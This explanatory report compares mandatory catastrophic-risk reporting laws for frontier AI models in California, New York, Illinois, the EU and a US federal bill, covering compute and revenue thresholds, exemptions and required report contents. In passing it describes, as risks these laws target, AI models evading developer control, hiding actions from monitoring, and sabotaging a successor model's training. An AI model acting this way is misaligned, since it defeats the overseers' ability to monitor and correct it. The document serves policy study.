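# Mandatory risk reporting for critical AI models, and the exemptions in compliance regimes

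## What are mandatory risk reports and exemptions?

Mandatory risk reporting laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to report in writing how those models could cause grave harm, what the companies do to prevent it, and what has gone wrong. California, the European Union and South Korea have such laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. No US federal law requires these reports, although members of Congress have introduced a bill that would.

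The US term "frontier model" means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a class that normally starts at 10^25 operations. "Critical model" here means either. Every regime also has exemptions, which free a developer from all or part of a duty or from the penalty for breaching it.

The case for mandatory risk reports is that developers know more about their models than officials do. A developer holds the training records, safety test results and logs of how a model behaved when the company's own engineers used it, while officials have mostly what the developer chose to share. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call this an information deficit between industry and government. They say that, as a result, early drafts of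 the EU AI Act had nothing on foundation models, the broad, adaptable systems behind today's chatbots. Regulators in some other industries have better access. Aviation authorities can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products.

Public records of AI accidents leave some risks unreported. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. It would not include a near miss or a test result suggesting that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues also expect that a duty to report test results would deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed. They base this partly on older industries such as aviation, and nobody had measured the effect in AI.

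Developers are asked to report on their models because they know things about them that outsiders don't, which also makes their reports hard to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement its law, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification is the harder part, since the state has to judge claims about a technology it does not build.

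### Four kinds of report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains all four kinds, and legislators in New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer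 or user.

A safety framework is a standing document that describes how a company manages these risks. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published voluntarily in May 2024, defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and describes what the company will do as a model approaches one. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website and follow it. A company that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

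A transparency report covers one model, and the developer publishes it no later than the day it releases the model or a substantially changed version. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies were already publishing similar documents called system cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, disclosed that the company was treating the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and had activated the corresponding safeguards. Under SB 53, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

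The internal-use risk report covers models that a developer uses inside the company, sometimes long before the public hears of them. Large frontier developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The agency must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public cannot inspect any that have been filed. A typical summary might cover whether a coding agent with access to the company's servers could get around the people and software monitoring it.

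Developers file incident reports with the government after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, for example, it is a critical safety incident if a model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report stays out of the public record, but the state will produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 1 January 2027. In New York, developers will send incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

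In California, the public can read a company's plans and its release-day summaries, while reports about what happens inside the company, or about failures, go to officials. The public sees less in the EU, where a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how developers can comply with the AI Act. According to a comparison updated in July 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, companies following the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office. They publish summaries only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

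### Two meanings of "exemption"

People use "exemption" to mean two different things, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about AI rules. The first is relief from the duty to report, as when a university laboratory does not have to file anything. The second is relief from some other duty, which a government grants to a developer because it reports. For example, a company that files its risk assessments might in return be exempt from a separate licensing rule or protected from a class of lawsuits.

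The main forms are these:

- Exclusion from scope leaves a developer or model outside the law altogether, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does for accredited universities in the state when they carry out academic research on AI models.
- Permitted withholding lets a developer that must report leave things out, and in California the grounds include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.
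- Substituted compliance treats one government's requirement as meeting another's: California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting, and a developer that opts into it satisfies the state by satisfying the federal rule.
- A safe harbour protects a developer from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, and SB 53 has a small one for statements about catastrophic risk that turn out to be misleading but that the developer made reasonably and in good faith.
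- A sandbox waiver suspends or relaxes chosen rules for a limited time while a regulator supervises the developer.
- Preemption displaces state law by federal law.

Exclusion, withholding and substituted compliance all apply to the report itself. Legislators can also offer safe harbours and sandbox waivers in exchange for reporting. Preemption doesn't fit neatly into either category. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Because the bar depends on the subject of the state rule, it would cover even a developer that had failed to file its federal reports. As a political bargain, though, it looks much like an exemption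 granted to the whole industry in exchange for reporting.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not exempt developers from other laws in exchange for risk reports. Each act makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws and provides that nothing in it relieves anyone of those other duties. Filing every document on time under SB 53 therefore does not reduce a developer's obligations under consumer-protection or product-liability law. Some participants in the policy debate have proposed trading reports for wider relief. Supporters hope this would make companies more forthcoming, while opponents fear the public would lose other protections.

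### From the 2023 executive order to SB 53

The first US reporting duty for these models came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful "dual-use" models, who held the model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the working model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to Kolt and colleagues, the duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on genetic sequence data with more than 10^23. The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 threshold.

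In September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Durán's *US targets AI risks with mandatory reporting* describes the rule as requiring both AI developers and cloud providers to report on frontier model development, cybersecurity measures and red-team results. The bureau never made the rule final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

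California had meanwhile tried to introduce stricter rules through Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have placed obligations on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI, calls the shutdown provision one of the most controversial in the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

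He also commissioned an expert study, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which appeared in June 2025. It centred on transparency, third-party testing and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the study in most respects, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the bill as adopting key elements of it. Legislators added mandatory outside review to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Large developers therefore need not use outside evaluators, though they must disclose the extent to which they did.

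Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after his veto. The new law did not really answer his objection, because it selects models by the same measure of training compute and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, so it covers no smaller models than the bill he had rejected. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. SB 53's duties are lighter than those in the vetoed bill. It mostly requires disclosures of a kind that the major developers had already begun to make voluntarily, and the legislature's stated reason for requiring them was that not all of those developers made them consistently or in enough detail. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding proposals stalled and those closest to industry practice became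 law.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in an accompanying memorandum to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the Act close to California's, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, differs in one respect, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

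### Where each regime stands

South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires companies behind very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the science ministry.

A June 2026 US executive order set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Two texts from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, combines frontier reporting with what Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a three-year preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). AI bills have generally moved slowly in the House. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17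 September.

| Regime | Legal status, December 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply | 2 August 2025; AI Office can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
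| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 22 January 2026 |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, not law | None; first safety frameworks due within a year of enactment |
| US Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | None |

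## Which models and developers must report, and which are exempt?

Whether a developer must file these reports usually depends on how much compute it used to train its largest model and how much revenue it earned the previous year. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and revenue as a proxy for whether the company can afford to comply. Both proxies are easier to measure than danger or ability to pay, but both are sometimes wrong. Other criteria include development spending, measured capability, and an official's judgment.

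### Training compute

California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, as would the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The EU presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of that, 10^25.

For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. In designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them in use, and 30 trillion training tokens:

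6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about seven times the EU line and a little under three-quarters of the US one. Suppose the developer then adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The total rises to 1.12 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in the United States too. The state laws and the federal bill all count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the line by training in stages.

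A company can be covered before it reaches the computing threshold. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who has at least begun training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that planned the extra reinforcement learning from the start would be a frontier developer on the first day of training. The definition also seems to exclude a business that adjusts someone else's large model with little computing power, because that business has not itself used the required amount.

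Only a handful of models are above 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that developers outside the three states are covered if people in those states can use their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that no research finding identifies 10^26 operations of training compute as the point where catastrophic risk begins. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that used this threshold, mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next major model, o1, improved because it had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it was allowed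 to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold.

The newer laws address part of this objection by counting reinforcement learning. None of them counts the computation a model uses while answering, which can also make it more capable. The state definitions also leave open some questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about training. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and it is unclear whether to count the computation used to write that text, or a run that failed and had to be restarted from a saved copy. Depending on the answers, a developer at 9.5 × 10^25 operations could be above or below the threshold, and officials in different states could decide differently.

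New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended definition omits this clause, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

Compute remains a test mainly because the alternatives are worse. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to replace the test but accept that no one has found a model property that works better as a proxy.

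### Revenue and spending

In all three states, the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer applies to gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the states' thresholds as materially identical. It advises developers below the thresholds to watch their growth, because a company that crosses one and is slow to comply can face large fines.

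A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has only three duties: to publish a basic transparency report, to report critical safety incidents, and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaches these duties faces no such penalty.

The case for lighter duties on small companies is that paperwork burdens a company with forty employees more than one with ten thousand, and could entrench the largest firms. Legislators in California said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier of AI development. The case against lighter duties is that having few customers doesn't make a company's model safer, and an AI company can raise billions from investors long before it sells anything.

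A hypothetical laboratory in its first full year has no parent company. It has earned $30 million, spent $3 billion on AI development, and just released the model from the example above, which was trained using 1.12 × 10^26 operations.

| Law, bill or proposal | Compute line | Financial test | The $30 million laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Large: over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Basic duties only, with no civil penalty |
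| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 (presumption) | None | Full duties if it offers the model in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developer | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Below this tier; basic duties, with penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Below this tier |
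| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | None | Over $1 billion in AI research and development spending last year, or planned this year | Covered |

The federal bill at least counts spending, which it defines broadly to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A large developer would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year, and a very large one would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter either tier. The laboratory has spent three times the amount required for the lower tier but is exempt because its revenue is $20 million too low. If meeting one threshold were enough, the bill would cover the laboratory, but also any frontier developer with modest sales and a small budget.

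Two features of the bill partly offset this. The laboratory would become a large developer soon after its revenue over 36 months passed $50 million, whereas under the state laws it could earn up to $500 million a year and remain small. The bill also applies its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day to every frontier developer, whatever its size.

The revenue test fails most clearly for models that a developer keeps in-house. A laboratory with few sales may run its best models mostly for its own engineers. Internal-use risk reports are supposed to cover this activity, but the state laws would not require the laboratory to file any.

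New York's first version would probably have covered a well-funded company with few sales. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to a legal summary published by PYMNTS. The National Law Review reports that Hochul secured the change to a revenue test to match California, creating "a unified benchmark" for the two states. The change left developers with one rule to learn instead of two, but it removed a test that could reach such a company.

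### Measured capability and official designation

In the EU, meeting the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer can argue against it. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and allows it to send arguments with the notification. The provider bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. If the arguments are insufficiently supported, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

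The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users. This allows it to designate a small model that turns out to be unusually capable, such as o1-mini. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. California, New York and Illinois give no official a comparable power and give developers no comparable right to a reassessment. In those states, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of how capable it is.

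The voluntary framework in the June 2026 US executive order uses a classified capability benchmark. Measuring capability directly avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy, and a developer can't train a model to fall just below a threshold it has never seen. But secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to know in advance whether it will be covered, and for outsiders to check. California has told its technology department to consider both of these criteria when it reviews the state's thresholds.

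Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that any rule based on dangerous capabilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, since finding one would trigger legal duties. That would be especially damaging now, when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. The incentive is weaker if officials run the tests themselves, but they can test only models they have access to, and usually only late in training.

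A law can also cover AI systems based on where people use them. For example, the "critical AI" category in a draft law by Chinese scholars can include systems on this basis. The US laws don't take this approach.

### Exclusions for research, universities and government

The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The first exclusion matters more for models a company never plans to sell, because the provider of a model intended for sale must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the notification threshold.

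The US states exempt certain transfers of models but have no general exception for research. A developer that gives a model to an outside group mainly to develop or evaluate it has not "deployed" it, so the developer does not yet have to publish a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to these purposes. This exclusion is sensible because otherwise a company would have to publish a report on a model before it could ask outside testers to help assess the risks. In the meantime, a large developer must still send the state its summaries of risks from internal use.

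Only New York exempts universities, and only for their academic research, so a college would not be exempt when selling access to a frontier model. The New York State Senate also exempted the Empire AI consortium, through which universities in the state share a computing centre, without limiting that exemption to academic research. In Illinois, a private university that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeded $500 million, as many universities' revenue does.

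The argument for exempting universities is that they publish their work and have no compliance departments to handle reporting. But a thief who copies a model's weights from a university server gets the same model as one who copies them from a company, which is the argument against the exemption. The exemption makes little difference for now, because Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms can build one. It would matter more if a publicly funded consortium acquired enough computing power to do so.

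Governments have mostly excluded themselves. New York and Illinois define a "person" who can be a developer as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation, so a state agency that trained a frontier model would have no duties under their laws. New York, Illinois and California all exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. California's act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. A company that builds models for the Pentagon therefore still has to report, except where the contract makes compliance impossible.

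The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a general-purpose model sold to both the public and an army is not exempt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that supplies a model in confidence for security reasons could delay publishing its transparency report until a wider release, provided it sent the report to the Commerce Department immediately. That seems better than a full exclusion. Supporters of military exemptions have a good reason to withhold details from the public, but that reason does not apply to cleared officials.

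### Open-source models

The most contested exclusion is for open-source models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The EU AI Act exempts providers of these models from some documentation duties, provided that they also publish information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider of an open model above the EU line has the same duties as any other provider above it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act have no open-source exception. Each defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing its weights. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

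Supporters of an exemption argue that open models let researchers study a system without the developer's permission and small companies build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Many open developers also earn little from their models. Publishing the weights is itself a form of transparency, because outside laboratories can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's account.

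Opponents of exempting open models point out that a company offering a model through its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw the model after release. An open developer can do none of this for copies that other people are running, and those people can remove the safeguards through further training. A risk assessment of an open model is therefore of little use unless it is done before release.

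Opponents of exempting open-weight developers have the better argument when the duty is to report. A developer can publish a transparency report and still release its weights. The report shows what the developer tested for before release, which the public can't learn by downloading the model. An exemption is easier to defend for duties that an open developer cannot fulfil, such as the requirement in SB 1047 to be able to shut a model down completely.

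Incident reporting fits open models poorly, even without an exemption. One kind of critical safety incident under the state laws involves unauthorised access to a model's weights, which hardly applies once anyone may download them. Another involves a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but developers do not monitor copies running on other people's computers. Developers must report incidents after discovering them or learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The developer of an open model may never hear about its misuse, and so would have little to report even though the rule covers it.

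### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should select companies instead of models. A firm that spent enough on AI research would be covered as a whole, whichever models it was training. They compare this with banking, where much of the regulation applies to the institution because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which works because what a company does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier. A frontier AI service, by contrast, changes constantly, as do the attacks on it.

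Some serious risks also don't depend on the properties of a particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Each might pass an assessment on its own, even though the combination should fail.

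Applying the rules to companies rather than to individual models would also avoid the need to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers are always adjusting, combining and extending the models they have. SB 53 leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks when a change is substantial enough to need a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have each company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in any of its systems, with an extra report before any decision likely to add serious risk.

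One objection is that a company could split itself into several firms, each spending just under the limit. According to the paper, courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and it would be hard to hide in an industry with so few firms. The state laws address this by combining affiliates' revenue.

The authors find a different objection harder to answer. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a small company could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a test based on spending would miss it. They reply that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers. A compute threshold would miss many of the same models, so the objection counts against both approaches.

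Their own sample wording is hard to apply too. It covers spending on models meant to reach "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could argue over at least as much as synthetic data. A large technology company would also have to decide which of its thousands of engineers were working towards such a model, and how much of their pay to count.

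Existing US laws apply to developers based on compute, but the safety framework they require must cover the company's governance, security and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step. However, the states chose a revenue test instead of the spending test the two propose, which exempts the $30 million laboratory that a spending test would have covered.

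### Who can raise or lower a threshold

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a fixed compute threshold, because more companies cross 10^26 operations with models that are no longer near the frontier. But as methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency doubled, a new model could match the one in the example with 5.6 × 10^25 operations, and no US threshold would apply to it.

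In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and send its recommendations to the legislature. It must favour definitions that are simple and, where possible, align with federal ones. New York's new office will include any recommended changes in its annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same from January 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to change the thresholds.

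The European Commission has more freedom. It can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In the meantime, it can use its power to designate models.

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would also have to choose the levels that best capture the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. But if those gains made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover them. Because the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on the same subjects,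 only Congress could extend the rules to those models.

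## What must a risk report say, and what may be withheld?

The state laws list the subjects that a safety framework and a transparency report must cover, but mostly let the developer decide how much to write about each. They specify even less about internal-use reports. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more than the state laws do.

### The safety framework

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the act, lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must address:

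- how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies, based on the results of those assessments
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
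- when it updates the framework, and which changes to a model are large enough to need a new transparency report
- how it secures unreleased model weights against both insiders and outsiders
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

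The company must review the framework every year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form, repeats the ten subjects but requires developers to describe them "in detail". In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) read this as a stricter requirement than California's. How much stricter it is will depend on how New York enforces the Act from 2027.

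SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so any voluntary promises in the framework become enforceable. For example, the law does not require outside testers, but a company that promises to have outside biologists test every new model before release could owe up to $1 million if it skips a test. If it also claimed to have run the test, it would violate a second rule, against false statements about compliance. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Latham & Watkins gives the same $1 million and $3 million maximums for Illinois.

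This arrangement punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a vague one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company therefore reduces its legal exposure when it replaces a promise not to release a dangerous model with a promise to think carefully about releasing it. It must publish and justify the change within 30 days, but no official has to approve it.

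The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The EU Code of Practice already sets minimum requirements for the companies that sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, probably because the Code contains more that a drafter can use.

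### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish its web address, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this describes a danger. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took under the framework, and these summaries are the useful part of the report. California and New York require the same information, and neither specifies how long or detailed a summary must be.

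A company must produce a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when it learns something new about a model it has already released. If it discovers in March that its January model is much better at breaking into computers than tests suggested, the transparency rules do not require it to revise the January report.

The states let developers define what counts as a substantial modification. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write the criteria, and the bill's examples include adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. Developers would also have to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies. But the bill is weaker than the state laws on accuracy. It would prohibit only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly includes, while California protects a misleading statement only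 if it was both honest and reasonable. An honest but careless misstatement could violate California's law but not the federal bill.

### The EU model report

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to argue that a model is acceptably safe, and to show the evidence. The argument comes from a risk assessment that they must finish before putting the model on the market.

The company first lists possible risks, which must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with the tiers in its framework, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It has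 to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. SB 53 has no such stopping rule, except where a developer has written one into its own framework.

The company then writes up the assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report. The Code's text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the report to contain:

- a description of the model, how the company built it, how the company has used it, and the principles it is meant to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's message)
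- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to the risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and human scores for comparison where they exist
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months
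- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none

The random samples help officials interpret the scores. A low score on a test of laboratory skills could mean that the model lacked the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testing software kept crashing. An official can't tell which from the score alone, but often could after reading five transcripts.

The conditions determine when the argument no longer holds. A company might justify releasing a model on the ground that it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If a customer then connects the model to better tools and it can carry out an attack without that help, the company must update the report. The company may also have to update it after a near miss, further training, or an increase in the computing power available when the model is used. For its most capable models, a company must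 send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and access have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed.

That last category is the Code's main relief for developers. To qualify, a model must do at most slightly better than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Kodama and Chen report Meta did, must still comply with the underlying law and show the AI Office that it does so by some other adequate means.

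### Models used only inside the company

Transparency reports and EU model reports are due at release, but by then a company's own staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model.

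Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones even when they are no more capable. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. A model that helps with research may be able to change the company's code, run experiments and access the systems that train its successor. If it sabotaged that training, the damage could carry over into later models. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because doing so would help competitors. Officials who saw only public releases would then know less and less about the models companies had.

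SB 53 requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" but doesn't prescribe the contents. The word "any" might suggest that a company with no assessment has nothing to send, though such a company would probably be violating its framework, which has to explain how it assesses these risks. A developer in California can replace the usual three-month schedule by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the new office has to agree to the schedule, and the FRONTIER Act would likewise require the Under Secretary's agreement. Illinois developers will send their summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

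The EU position is less clear because the AI Act does not state whether its duties cover internal use. But the Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, and the model report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

### A common standard for internal-use reports

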